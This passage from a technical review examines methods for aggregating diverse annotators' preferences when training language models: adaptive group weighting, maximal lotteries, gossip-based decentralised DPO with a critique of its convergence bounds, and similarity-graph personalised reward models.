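This formula is a reversed softmax, so a group with a low running score gets a high weight. The 0.1 is the temperature, and a lower temperature makes the weights more unequal. Running scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70 give weights of about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 put over 99% of the weight on the last group. With gaps that wide, the rule is almost the same as taking the minimum, although every group still keeps some weight, which Srewa and colleagues present as an advantage.

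The server then computes the reward for each answer as

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

The server uses the weights only while the groups' scores are uneven. It computes a fairness index, which is 1/(1 + (standard deviation/mean)²) for the groups' scores on each question, averaged over all the questions. If the index reaches 0.99, the server switches to a plain average. If three groups scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on every question, the index would be 0.74 and the weights would apply. If they scored 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, it would be 0.997 and the server would ignore the weights. Because the index measures only evenness, three scores of 0.2 have an index of 1, which is higher than the index for 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

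APPA's formula looks like Park and colleagues' but uses positive exponents, where a rule that penalises inequality needs negative ones. If two groups have equal past scores, each has a weight of 0.5. A response they score 0.9 and 0.1 then gets a reward of 0.27, while one they both score 0.5 gets 0.25. APPA therefore gives the unequal response the higher reward, contrary to the Pigou-Dalton principle. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that they modified the original rule and that an underserved group will not have more influence on every response. A fixed α of −5 gives a group more weight whenever its current score is low, as the 95% figure above shows, although it does not account for past scores. This contradicts their claim that no single fixed α could give more weight to underserved groups.

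The positive exponents have little effect in practice, because the weights add up to 1 and the curve is nearly straight over such a short range. APPA therefore behaves much like a weighted average whose weights depend on past scores. It can help a group that the model serves badly on most subjects, but does little for one that the model serves badly on a single issue. If a country's answers match the model's on most subjects but clash on religion, the country's running score stays high and it gets no extra weight on questions about religion.

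### Results with countries and demographic groups

In the earlier of the two studies, Srewa and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on 2,554 Pew questions, treating each country as a client. They compared four rules with the model after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage that trained it to imitate answers averaged over the population. These are the results when the model ranked the options and each country scored the ranking by a Borda measure, which gives more credit for placing the most popular options correctly.

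| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average and the most even scores. Srewa and colleagues write that it also did the most for the worst-served country, but they support this with average scores. In their table, that country did slightly better under plain averaging. The maximum rule, which considers only the most satisfied country, also did surprisingly well. When the researchers trained with a different ranking score, it gave the worst-served country 0.44 on the Borda measure, against 0.40 to 0.42 for the other rules. That would be unlikely if the countries' answers conflicted sharply, and Srewa and colleagues concede that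 agreement may be relatively easy on this survey.

The adaptive rule probably never took effect in some of the tests. This version switched to plain averaging once the fairness index reached 0.9, rather than 0.99. When the model predicted percentages and countries scored them by cosine similarity, the index was already 0.97 before reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, the adaptive rule and plain averaging produced identical results on several measures.

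The higher threshold in APPA corrects this. The later study also added two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, and a second dataset, OpinionQA, in which the clients are American demographic groups such as Protestants, Republicans or people earning over $100,000. Each cell below gives the average score, followed by the score of the worst-served group.

| Task | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
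|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, percentages | Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking | Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
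| US groups, percentages | Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| US groups, ranking | Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

In the tests with countries, APPA had the highest average and the highest minimum for every model. Results for the American groups were more mixed. In the ranking task, the minimum rule gave the worst-served group a higher score than APPA did with Llama and Qwen. In the percentages task, the minimum rule had a higher average than APPA with Qwen (0.823 against 0.780), though the table omits Qwen's results for this task.

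Srewa and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 28% for the worst-served group. That figure comes from Gemma's rankings for countries, where the lowest score was 0.461 under APPA and 0.359 under the average rule. But before any fine-tuning, Gemma's lowest score was 0.434. Supervised fine-tuning on the most common answer to each question had cut this to 0.329, so much of APPA's gain made up for that drop. APPA's lowest score was about 6% higher than the original model's. In the ranking task with American groups, no rule raised the lowest score above its level before reinforcement learning for either Gemma (0.318) or Qwen (0.239).

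It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the weights. In the percentages task with countries, Gemma's worst-served country under the average rule was only 0.027 below the mean. At a temperature of 0.1, that gap gives a country about 1.3 times the weight of a typical one. An adjustment this small might be expected to help the worst-served country a little and hurt the others, yet the average score rose too. Qwen's score under the average rule barely changed during training, from 0.730 to 0.726, which looks more like a failed run than a majority overriding a minority. The results have no margins of error, so some of the differences may be variation between runs.

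Most countries answered only some of the questions, so PluralLLM estimated the missing answers, and the researchers used these estimates both as targets for training the language models and as the standard for testing them. If the estimates for unusual groups are too close to typical answers, a language model could score well for those groups while misjudging what they think. The scores need checking against survey answers that were not given to PluralLLM.

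We can also learn little about individual annotators from these experiments, because each client is a whole country or demographic group. Clients have equal weight, so India counts as much as Australia. The models are small by current standards, at 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and only fill in percentages or rank options. Group opinions of a long answer about grief or abortion would be harder to predict and to score.

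### One number per worker

Evolution strategies are a way of training neural networks without computing gradients. Each of many workers tries a slightly different, randomly altered copy of the model and reports how well it did, a number called its fitness. The server then moves the parameters θ towards the alterations that did best:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

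Here εᵢ is worker i's random alteration, σ its size, Fᵢ the fitness, N the number of workers and η the step size. If two workers try exactly opposite alterations and report fitnesses of 0.7 and 0.4, the parameters move in the first worker's direction in proportion to the difference, 0.3. A computer can regenerate each alteration from a shared random seed and the worker's index, so each worker needs to send only its fitness.

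This method used to be too slow for large models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, by Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, introduced a faster version called EGGROLL, which builds each alteration from two thin matrices instead of a full matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training speed for models with billions of parameters, and results competitive with a standard reinforcement-learning method on reasoning tasks. The workers still have to run the model, and one number carries little information, so the method can need many workers. To train a small language model from scratch, the researchers used 262,144 altered copies per step. Collecting that many fresh human judgements at every step would be impractical.

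*EGGROLL-IPO*, by Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues, adapts this method so that a population can train a shared model according to its own preferences. The difficulty is choosing the fitness. If a worker reports +1 when its copy's response beats a randomly chosen rival and −1 when it loses, each response's average is its win rate minus its loss rate. Ranking responses by this average reproduces the Borda count, which can put the majority's choice second. Lamerton and colleagues instead use the online identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss, whose target they identify as a maximal lottery.

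A maximal lottery is a way of choosing responses at random that no other way of choosing can beat on average. If M(y, y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y, the lottery p must satisfy, for every response y′,

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,M(y,y') \ge 0$$

When one response beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always chooses it. In the earlier example with five annotators, it chooses A, although B has the highest Borda count. The choice becomes random when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery then chooses A a quarter of the time, B half the time and C a quarter of the time. The Borda count would put C first because of its large win over A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find such a lottery efficiently.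 For a language model, the match is only approximate. Halpern and colleagues explain that training of this kind reaches the maximal lottery exactly when the prompt is fixed, the list of responses is finite and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model.

Lamerton and colleagues compared their fitness with the simple ±1 version in three controlled experiments, using EGGROLL for both. The experiments covered cyclic preferences, the effect of irrelevant options, and convergence on whole sequences of text. Their version did better in all three. These experiments tested whether training reaches its mathematical target, so they don't show how well it would work with the noisy judgements of a real population.

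They also describe the maximal lottery as the only rule of its kind that satisfies Arrow's axioms. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, so the claim depends on how one adapts those conditions to lotteries. One condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, usually requires that adding a third option not change how A compares with B. Maximal lotteries fail this version. In the cycle above, the lottery always chooses A if A and B are the only options, but once C is available it chooses B twice as often as A. Maximal lotteries do satisfy a weaker version, in which removing an option that had no chance of being chosen changes nothing. The Borda count fails even this version, since removing C from the five-annotator example moves A ahead of B.

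With only two responses, a maximal lottery protects the minority no better than a policy that maximises a single pooled reward, because both always choose the majority's favourite.

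## What changes when there is no server?

The decentralised training described earlier relies on gossip averaging. It is called gossip because what one participant learns reaches distant participants only by passing from neighbour to neighbour.

Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011), in *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data*, designed an early version for networks in which each computer holds one private record, such as a person's profile or ratings. One record is too little to train a model on, so each computer regularly sends its newest model, rather than its record, to a random peer. The peer can merge it with the previous model it received, update the result using its own record and later pass it on. A similar arrangement could suit annotators who have each judged only one pair of responses.

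Most of the theory assumes regular rounds in which everyone averages and then takes a gradient step. The mixing matrix M affects how fast the participants come to agree and whose preferences the agreed model reflects.

### How fast averaging spreads

The theory usually requires M to be symmetric and doubly stochastic. In a doubly stochastic matrix, every row and every column adds up to 1. The row sums ensure that each participant computes a weighted average. Averaging also leaves the network's mean unchanged, because the column sums give each participant's parameters the same total weight.

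Participants can choose such weights without a coordinator. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020) describes a common rule, Metropolis-Hastings weights. Two linked participants give each other's parameters a weight of 1/(d + 1), where d is the larger of their two neighbour counts. Each participant gives the remaining weight to its own parameters. On a ring, everyone has two neighbours, so all the weights are one third.

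The number ρ is the largest fraction of the participants' disagreement that can survive one round of averaging:

$$\rho = \Big\| M - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} \Big\|$$

The matrix subtracted from M would replace everyone's parameters with the overall mean in a single step. The spectral gap is 1 − ρ. One round produces complete agreement when ρ is 0, but agreement takes many rounds when ρ is close to 1. The table gives the values for Metropolis-Hastings weights. The last two columns show how many rounds of averaging it takes to halve the most persistent disagreement.

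| Network | ρ, 5 participants | Rounds to halve, 5 participants | Rounds to halve, 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone linked) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 0.54 | 1.1 | 530 |
| Star (all linked to one hub) | 0.80 | 3.1 | 69 |
| Path (a line) | 0.87 | 5.1 | 2,100 |

The complete network is fast but requires sending a lot of data. If 100 participants exchanged the 670-megabyte adapter described earlier, each would send about 66 gigabytes per round, compared with 1.3 gigabytes on a ring.

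Sources disagree about the star network. *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) puts it in the same class as the complete network, while *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (2017) finds it slow under Metropolis weights. This is probably because they differ in what they allow the hub to do. A hub that collects everyone's parameters and sends back their mean is fast, but it acts as a server. If M is doubly stochastic, the hub's weights on the others cannot exceed 1 in total, so each of the others can give the hub only a small weight in return. With five participants, no symmetric choice of weights brings ρ below 0.75.

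### Two annotators who want opposite things

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, the reward gap between responses A and B. One annotator's ideal value is +1 and the other's is −1. For simplicity, let their losses be ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². If each annotator trained a model alone, the two models would reach θ = +1 and θ = −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would pick A 73% and 27% of the time.

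Now let them average their parameters equally in every round, with a step size of 0.1. If both start at their ideals, the first round takes both to 0. Each then takes a step towards its own ideal, to +0.1 and −0.1. The next round cancels these steps, and each takes another, slightly smaller one. The two models settle where

$$\theta_1 = 0 + 0.1\,(1 - \theta_1), \qquad \theta_1 = \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 0.09$$

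and θ₂ is −0.09. The first annotator's model now predicts that A wins 52% of the time, and the second's predicts 48%. With a step size of 0.01, the models would settle at about ±0.01. Convergence here means agreement on a compromise, and the small difference that remains comes from the step size. If the annotators gave each other a weight of only 0.1, the models would settle at ±0.33. That would preserve more of the disagreement, but only because the link was weak.

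Chen and Sayed (2012), in *Distributed Pareto Optimization via Diffusion Strategies*, proved a general version of this result. Participants with conflicting objectives all end up close to the same Pareto optimal solution, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee of fairness because, in the example, every value from −1 to +1 is Pareto optimal, including each annotator's own ideal.

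The weights determine which compromise the network reaches. With doubly stochastic weights and equal step sizes, the network minimises the plain average of the participants' losses. The small clinic that had a tenth of the influence under federated averaging would therefore have a third in a network with the two hospitals. Chen and Sayed (2013), in *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks*, show that other weights lead the network towards other Pareto optimal solutions. For example, if five participants form a star and each takes the mean of its own and its neighbours' parameters, the hub has 5/13 of the influence and each of the others has 2/13. The hub's preferences count two and a half times as much as any other participant's because it has more neighbours.

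An annotator's influence also grows with their step size. If the second annotator in the example secretly doubled theirs, the compromise would move from 0 to about −0.33. A server could limit such changes, but in a peer-to-peer network the neighbours would have to detect them from the parameters they receive.

In *PEPPER*, Belal, Bellet and colleagues (2022) note that decentralised methods are usually designed to give every participant a model close to the one a server would have produced, but users of a recommender system mainly want recommendations that suit them. Deliberately keeping the models separate requires a different training objective.

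### What Jiang assumes

Jiang's paper on distributed DPO, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, gives convergence results for FedDPO, which uses a server, and DecDPO, which uses gossip averaging instead. Both are meant to produce one shared policy, unlike FedPDPO, a personalised method developed at about the same time.

The analysis rests on the following assumptions:

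- The policy is log-linear, so the log-probability of each action is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. Real language models are not log-linear.
- Each client's gradient estimate is correct on average, and its variance is at most v.
- The heterogeneity κ² is bounded. This is the mean squared distance between the clients' gradients and the average gradient. In the two-annotator example, it is 1 for every θ.
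- Gradients change smoothly as the parameters change, at a rate of at most B.
- Steps far apart in a response have almost independent effects on the gradient.
- For DecDPO, M is symmetric and doubly stochastic, and ρ is less than 1.

Jiang uses the log-linear form to derive explicit values for B and v, which both grow in proportion to response length. Longer responses would therefore need smaller training steps. But the derivation averages over responses drawn from the current policy, whereas the comparisons come from a fixed dataset. On a fixed dataset, the effects of successive steps could add up instead of cancelling, so B and v could grow faster than in Jiang's formulas.

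The squared gradient of the average loss measures progress. A value near 0 shows that training has almost stopped changing the shared policy, but the policy may not be the best one available.

### The federated bound fails a simple test

In each round of FedDPO, the server picks S of the N clients, and each takes E training steps of size η before the usual averaging. Jiang states that after R rounds the squared gradient, averaged over the rounds, is at most

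$$\frac{2D}{\eta E R} + \frac{8B\eta v}{S} + 16B^2\eta^2 E\kappa^2 + \frac{16B^2\eta^2E^2 v}{S}$$

where D is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second and fourth come from noisy gradients. The third comes from client drift, which happens when clients take several steps alone and move towards their own ideals instead of the shared optimum. As the step size falls, the last three terms disappear.

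Jiang also states a lower bound of order Eκ²/S on the worst-case error of any algorithm. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds or the step size, so it contradicts the other result, which implies that the error from disagreement vanishes.

The two-annotator example shows that neither result holds as stated. It belongs to the family of problems that Jiang uses to prove the lower bound, in which half the clients have one ideal and half have the opposite one. Let the server pick one of the two annotators at random in each round, and let that annotator take one step of size 0.01, which the theorem allows. There is no noise, and B and κ² are both 1. The shared model keeps moving a little towards +1 or −1, depending on who was picked. Over a long run, its average squared gradient is

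$$\frac{\eta}{2 - \eta} = \frac{0.01}{1.99} \approx 0.0050$$

The upper bound falls to 16η², or 0.0016, but the true error is three times that. In this example, the bound fails at every step size the theorem permits. The lower bound also fails, because it requires the error to stay above some fixed positive constant, but cutting the step size to 0.001 reduces the error to 0.0005, and smaller steps reduce it further.

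Both proofs contain errors. In the upper-bound proof, Jiang derives a term, 2κ², that does not depend on the step size η, then replaces it with terms that shrink as η shrinks. Jiang argues that a small enough η permits this, but a small η makes the new terms too small to bound the original one, so the step is invalid. In the lower-bound proof, Jiang derives an error proportional to (ηE)²κ²/S for a fixed step size and then sets η in proportion to 1/E. The Es cancel, leaving κ²/S rather than Eκ²/S. The proof also considers only one fixed step size, although the theorem is stated for every algorithm.

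Koloskova and colleagues proved that when all clients take part, training can reach any desired accuracy with a small enough step and enough rounds, even if the clients' ideal models are far apart. The result covers both federated averaging and gossip. Heterogeneity does make training slower. Their lower bound for gossip on an incomplete network implies that making the error 100 times smaller can require about ten times as many rounds, even without noise.

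When only some clients take part, a fixed step size leaves a lasting error. In the example, this error is roughly ηE/2, so going from one local step to six raises it from 0.005 to 0.030. A developer can reduce it by picking more clients, taking fewer local steps or shrinking the step size over time. But even with no error, the shared model would only match the compromise exactly.

### The decentralised bound needs two corrections

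For DecDPO, Jiang bounds the squared gradient at the mean of the participants' parameters:

$$\frac{2D}{\eta R} + \frac{32B^2\eta^2 v}{1-\rho^2} + \frac{16B^2\eta^2\kappa^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The three terms represent the distance still to go, the noise in the gradients and the conflict between participants. The network's effect depends on 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1 for a complete network, 1.4 for a ring of five and 4.2 for a path of five. If the step size is proportional to 1/√R, the first term shrinks like 1/√R and the others like 1/R. Halving the error then takes about four times as many rounds, and the network has little effect in a long enough run. Jiang concludes that training without a server has no lasting disadvantage compared with centralised DPO.

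The proof has two gaps. First, Jiang tracks disagreement with a standard inequality that doubles the share surviving each round, but this factor of 2 is missing from the next line. With the factor kept, the argument fails whenever ρ exceeds about 0.71, as ρ does on a path of five participants. A more careful inequality repairs the proof but gives a heterogeneity term that grows with 1/(1 − ρ²)², as in Koloskova and colleagues' rates. On a ring of 100 participants, that factor is about 145,000, compared with about 380 in Jiang's version. Second, the proof omits a noise term of order Bηv/N, which shrinks like 1/√R when the step size is proportional to 1/√R.

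The overall rate therefore remains 1/√R after both corrections, but a poorly connected network may need far more rounds than Jiang's formula implies before that rate applies. The missing term also shows that cooperation helps, because noise averages out as more participants join.

These are worst-case bounds, and actual networks may do better. Koloskova and colleagues trained simple models on networks of 25 participants and found that the shape of the network made no visible difference when the gradients were very noisy. Human comparisons are noisy too, so a sparse network may perform better than the formulas imply. Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (2023), in *Beyond spectral gap (extended)*, report that the spectral gap does not predict how well a network performs in deep learning.

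One reason is that the gap doesn't reflect whether linked annotators agree. *Refined Convergence and Topology Learning for Decentralized SGD with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) shows that convergence speed also depends on how well the differences between neighbours cancel out. On a ring of six annotators, three at +1 and three at −1, one round of averaging leaves everyone a third of a unit from the overall mean if the two camps alternate. If each camp sits together, the annotator in the middle of each is still a full unit away, although ρ is the same in both arrangements. Linking like-minded annotators therefore slows consensus, which is a drawback only if consensus is the goal.

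### What the experiments measured

Jiang tested both methods on two datasets, using DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters. Five clients each received 120 comparisons and trained for 80 rounds, with three random seeds. In Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), the preferred response is the Reddit answer with more votes. HH-RLHF contains annotators' judgements of how helpful and harmless an AI assistant's replies were.

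To test the effect of the network, Jiang measured the consensus error, which is the mean squared distance between the clients' parameters and their average.

| Network | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Consensus error, SHP | Consensus error, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Ring | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Star | 2.8 | 0.40 | 1.72 |
| Path | 4.2 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The errors are in the predicted order except for the star, but Jiang's claim that they closely follow 1/(1 − ρ²) is too strong. The formula predicts an error three times as large on the path as on the ring, but the measured error was about nine times as large on SHP and between five and six times as large on HH-RLHF. The squared version predicts a ratio of about nine, which fits SHP well, although the figures are approximate and the experiment differs from the theory in other ways. For example, each client took five local steps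 per round instead of one and used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

The star had a higher error than the path on both datasets. Jiang lists the star's ρ as 0.45, which would make it better connected than the ring, and attributes the anomaly to asymmetric weights around the hub. But a five-node star with symmetric, doubly stochastic weights cannot have a ρ below 0.75, so either the listed value is wrong or the weights broke the theorem's assumptions. The table above uses the Metropolis-Hastings value of 0.80, which explains some of the anomaly but still predicts a lower error for the star than for the path.

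Jiang also varied the number of local steps. On SHP, the final gap, a measure of how far training still had to go, was about 0.87 with one step per round, 0.10 with three and 0.04 with six. More steps helped because one step per round made little progress at the learning rate of 0.0001. Even at a learning rate of 0.1, six steps ended with a smaller gap than one, so the experiments never reached the point where client drift outweighs the benefit of extra training.

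Out-of-date models did much more damage. In a real system, a slow client may start from a copy of the shared model that is several rounds old, which is known as staleness. The theory predicts a penalty that grows with the delay and is small when steps are small. On SHP, the version without delays reached about 0.30 by round 80, while versions with delays of up to two and five rounds reached only about 0.70 and 0.72. On HH-RLHF, the delayed versions made almost no progress. Jiang accepts that this is worse than the theory predicts. For annotators who train on phones and often go offline, staleness could matter more than the shape of the network.

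Among the methods compared, DecDPO on a ring had the lowest final gradient norm and pooled DPO had the highest. This reverses the result of the small trial by Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, in which pooled training did much better. The amount of training explains much of the difference. Pooled DPO used four comparisons per step, while the five clients together used 20 and took several steps per round. Jiang attributes DecDPO's lead to this extra local computation rather than to any advantage of the architecture.

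The clients also did not represent annotators with conflicting values. Jiang gave each client a separate slice of the data, so no two clients held the same comparisons, but the values behind those comparisons did not necessarily differ. In SHP, each preference already combines the votes of many Reddit users.

Finally, the experiments measured training loss, gradients and consensus error, none of which shows whether any annotator benefited. In the two-annotator example, a shared model at 0 has zero gradient and no consensus error, but it predicts that each annotator will pick A half the time, when one picks A 73% of the time and the other 27%. To find out whether annotators benefit, researchers would need to hold back some of each person's choices and test whether the shared model predicts them better than a model trained only on that person's comparisons.

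## How does a similarity graph let each annotator keep a separate reward model?

A similarity graph lets each annotator keep a separate reward model, whereas gossip averaging over the same kind of network draws everyone towards one compromise. A link between two annotators pulls their models together, more strongly when the two people seem more alike. Someone who has judged only twenty pairs of responses can then learn from similar annotators without adopting the majority's view.

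*Decentralized Collaborative Learning of Personalized Models over Networks* (Vanhaesebrouck, Bellet and Tommasi, 2016) presents two methods of this kind that need no server. Its motivating example is a film recommender in which each user has rated only a few films on a phone and needs help from people with similar taste.

### The objective

Let θᵢ be the parameters of annotator i's reward model and Lᵢ the Bradley-Terry loss, summed over that annotator's own comparisons. The edge weight sᵢⱼ is an estimate of how alike annotators i and j are, with zero meaning no link. Training minimises

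$$\sum_i L_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|\theta_i - \theta_j\|^2$$

where the second sum takes each pair of annotators once. The coupling strength γ determines how much accuracy on their own comparisons annotators give up in order to resemble their neighbours. When γ is 0, everyone trains alone. As γ grows, all the models in a connected part of the graph approach the single model that pooling those annotators' comparisons would give. Annotators in unconnected parts never affect one another, so a graph with two separate halves would produce two shared models.

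Vanhaesebrouck and colleagues use a slightly different objective that multiplies each annotator's loss by the total weight of that annotator's links. The pull on each model then depends on the average of its neighbours, so gaining another neighbour does not make the pull outweigh the annotator's own comparisons. But the change also gives better-connected annotators more influence. In a star of five annotators with equal links, the hub has four links and each of the others has one. Under strong coupling, the hub's loss counts for half the total, compared with a fifth in the objective above.

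### What each annotator computes and sends

To find the update for annotator i, differentiate the objective with respect to θᵢ. The annotator's own loss contributes ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ), and each link contributes γsᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ). A gradient step of size η is therefore

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\nabla L_i(\theta_i) - \eta\gamma\sum_j s_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Each neighbour j has to send only its current parameters θⱼ to annotator i, who doesn't need anyone else's comparisons, losses or gradients, or a list of who else is in the network. As with gossip averaging, traffic grows with the number of neighbours, so a practical graph has few links.

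The graph Laplacian is a matrix that collects all these pulls. Its diagonal holds each annotator's total link weight, and its other entries are the edge weights with a minus sign. Suppose that annotators 1 and 2 have a link of weight 1, annotators 2 and 3 have a link of weight 0.5, and their reward gaps between responses A and B are 1, 0.8 and −1. Then

$$\Lambda\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.7 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

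With γ = 1 and η = 0.1, the links lower annotator 2's gap from 0.8 to 0.73. The weaker link has more effect than the stronger one here because annotator 3 is much further away. In matrix form, the whole penalty is (γ/2)θᵀΛθ.

Vanhaesebrouck and colleagues' simpler method, model propagation, separates the two parts of the objective. Each annotator first trains a model alone, then repeatedly averages it with the neighbours' current models. The weight on the model trained alone depends on a confidence value c, the annotator's number of examples divided by the largest number any annotator has. If the method gives neighbours and data equal importance, an annotator with c = 1 puts half the weight on the model they trained alone, while one with a twentieth as many examples puts 5% on theirs. Annotators don't have to synchronise their updates. An annotator becomes active at random, picks a neighbour,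 swaps models with them and updates. Vanhaesebrouck and colleagues proved that the expected value of every model converges to the optimum.

The other method, collaborative learning, fits each annotator's model to their data while keeping neighbours' models similar. It uses ADMM, a standard technique for splitting an optimisation problem between computers. Neighbours must send each other four lists of numbers, each as long as a model: the sender's model, the sender's copy of the receiver's model, and two sets of corrections that force the copies to agree. For convex losses, the error after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

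The researchers tested both methods on 100 simulated agents, each of which had to learn a classification rule from 1 to 20 examples. Both methods did much better than having each agent train alone, and a single shared model did very poorly. Collaborative learning was more accurate, but model propagation converged about ten times faster. The researchers calculated the edge weights from the true rules that the agents were trying to learn, so the test shows how well the methods work with a nearly perfect graph.

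### Gossip with a fixed step size solves the same problem

Collecting the terms in each annotator's parameters turns the update above into the gossip update given earlier, with the mixing matrix

$$M = I - \eta\gamma\Lambda$$

where I is the identity matrix. Two linked annotators give each other a mixing weight of Mᵢⱼ = ηγsᵢⱼ. Read in the other direction, gossip with a symmetric mixing matrix and a fixed step size minimises the similarity-graph objective with

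$$\gamma s_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\eta}$$

This explains why the two annotators in the previous section kept more of their disagreement when their link was weak. With a step size of 0.1, equal averaging gives a coupling of 0.5/0.1 = 5, while a mixing weight of 0.1 gives a coupling of 1.

Ordinary gossip gives each participant a slightly personal model, and the step size controls how personal it is. Halving the step size to make training more stable also doubles the coupling γ between models. On a ring with mixing weights of one third, a step size of 0.0001 implies a γ of about 3,300, which leaves little room for the models to differ. A developer who wants separate models should choose γ directly and shrink the mixing weights along with the step size.

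### When a link helps and when it hurts

Sharing reduces noise but introduces bias. Suppose two annotators have ideal reward gaps of +d and −d, and each has estimated their own gap from a limited number of comparisons. The estimates are independent and correct on average, with variance v. For simplicity, let each annotator's loss be half the squared distance from their estimate, and let s₁₂ = 1.

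Adding the two update rules shows that the link leaves the average of the two models unchanged. Subtracting them shows that it multiplies the difference between the models by

$$c = \frac{1}{1+2\gamma}$$

The expected squared error of each annotator's model is then

$$\frac{v}{2} + \frac{c^2 v}{2} + (1-c)^2 d^2$$

The first two terms come from noise in the average and in the difference. The last term is the bias from pulling each annotator towards the other. The table uses v = 1, roughly the variance from four judgements of an evenly balanced pair.

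| Training | Error when ideals are ±0.5 | Error when ideals are ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone (γ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linked, γ = 1 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Fully pooled | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| Linked, best γ for that pair | 0.67 (γ = 1) | 0.94 (γ = 0.06) |

Of the two annotators with ideals of ±0.5, one picks A 62% of the time and the other 38%. They still benefit from a link, because four judgements each are too few to measure their difference reliably. But linking annotators who differ more can increase the error. With ideals of ±2, the figures are 88% and 12%, and the same link more than doubles the error compared with no link.

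Full pooling beats training alone only if d² is below v/2. A weaker link tolerates more disagreement, and helps whenever

$$d^2 < \frac{v}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)$$

The best coupling is v/(4d²), so a weak enough coupling always helps a little, even between annotators with opposite preferences. The best value falls as annotators supply more comparisons. With 40 comparisons each instead of four, v drops to about 0.1, and pooling beats training alone only if d is below about 0.22.

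The developer doesn't know d and will probably choose one γ for everybody. Suppose that 90% of linked pairs have ideals of ±0.5 and 10% have ideals of ±2. Setting γ to 0.4 minimises the average error, reducing it from 1.00 to 0.78, but raises the error for the mismatched 10% to 1.44. Those annotators would do better alone, and a test that reports only average accuracy would not show this.

Several weak links can do as much harm as one strong link. Suppose a dissenter with an ideal of −2 has ten neighbours whose models stay at +2, each with a link of weight 0.1. With γ = 1, the links together have as much influence as the dissenter's own data, so the dissenter's model settles at 0. It then predicts an even split on a question where the dissenter rejects A 88% of the time.

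*Data-Topology Compatibility Enables Personalization in Decentralized Learning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a larger simulated network of 14 agents, in four groups with ideals of 1, 0.4, −0.2 and −1. The groups formed a line, and each agent was linked to every member of the adjacent groups but to no one in its own. On this graph, the average excess loss, meaning the loss above that of each agent's ideal model, was 0.180, compared with 0.250 when agents trained alone and 0.256 under the best single shared model.

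Linking agents from different groups helped because adjacent groups differed by only 0.6 or 0.8, which is small compared with the training noise. The noise accounts for about 0.168 of the network's excess loss, and the bias for only 0.012. The noise comes from continuing to train on fresh data at a fixed step size. An agent training alone could reduce it by shrinking the step size, so the network's advantage over training alone does not measure the benefit of sharing scarce comparisons.

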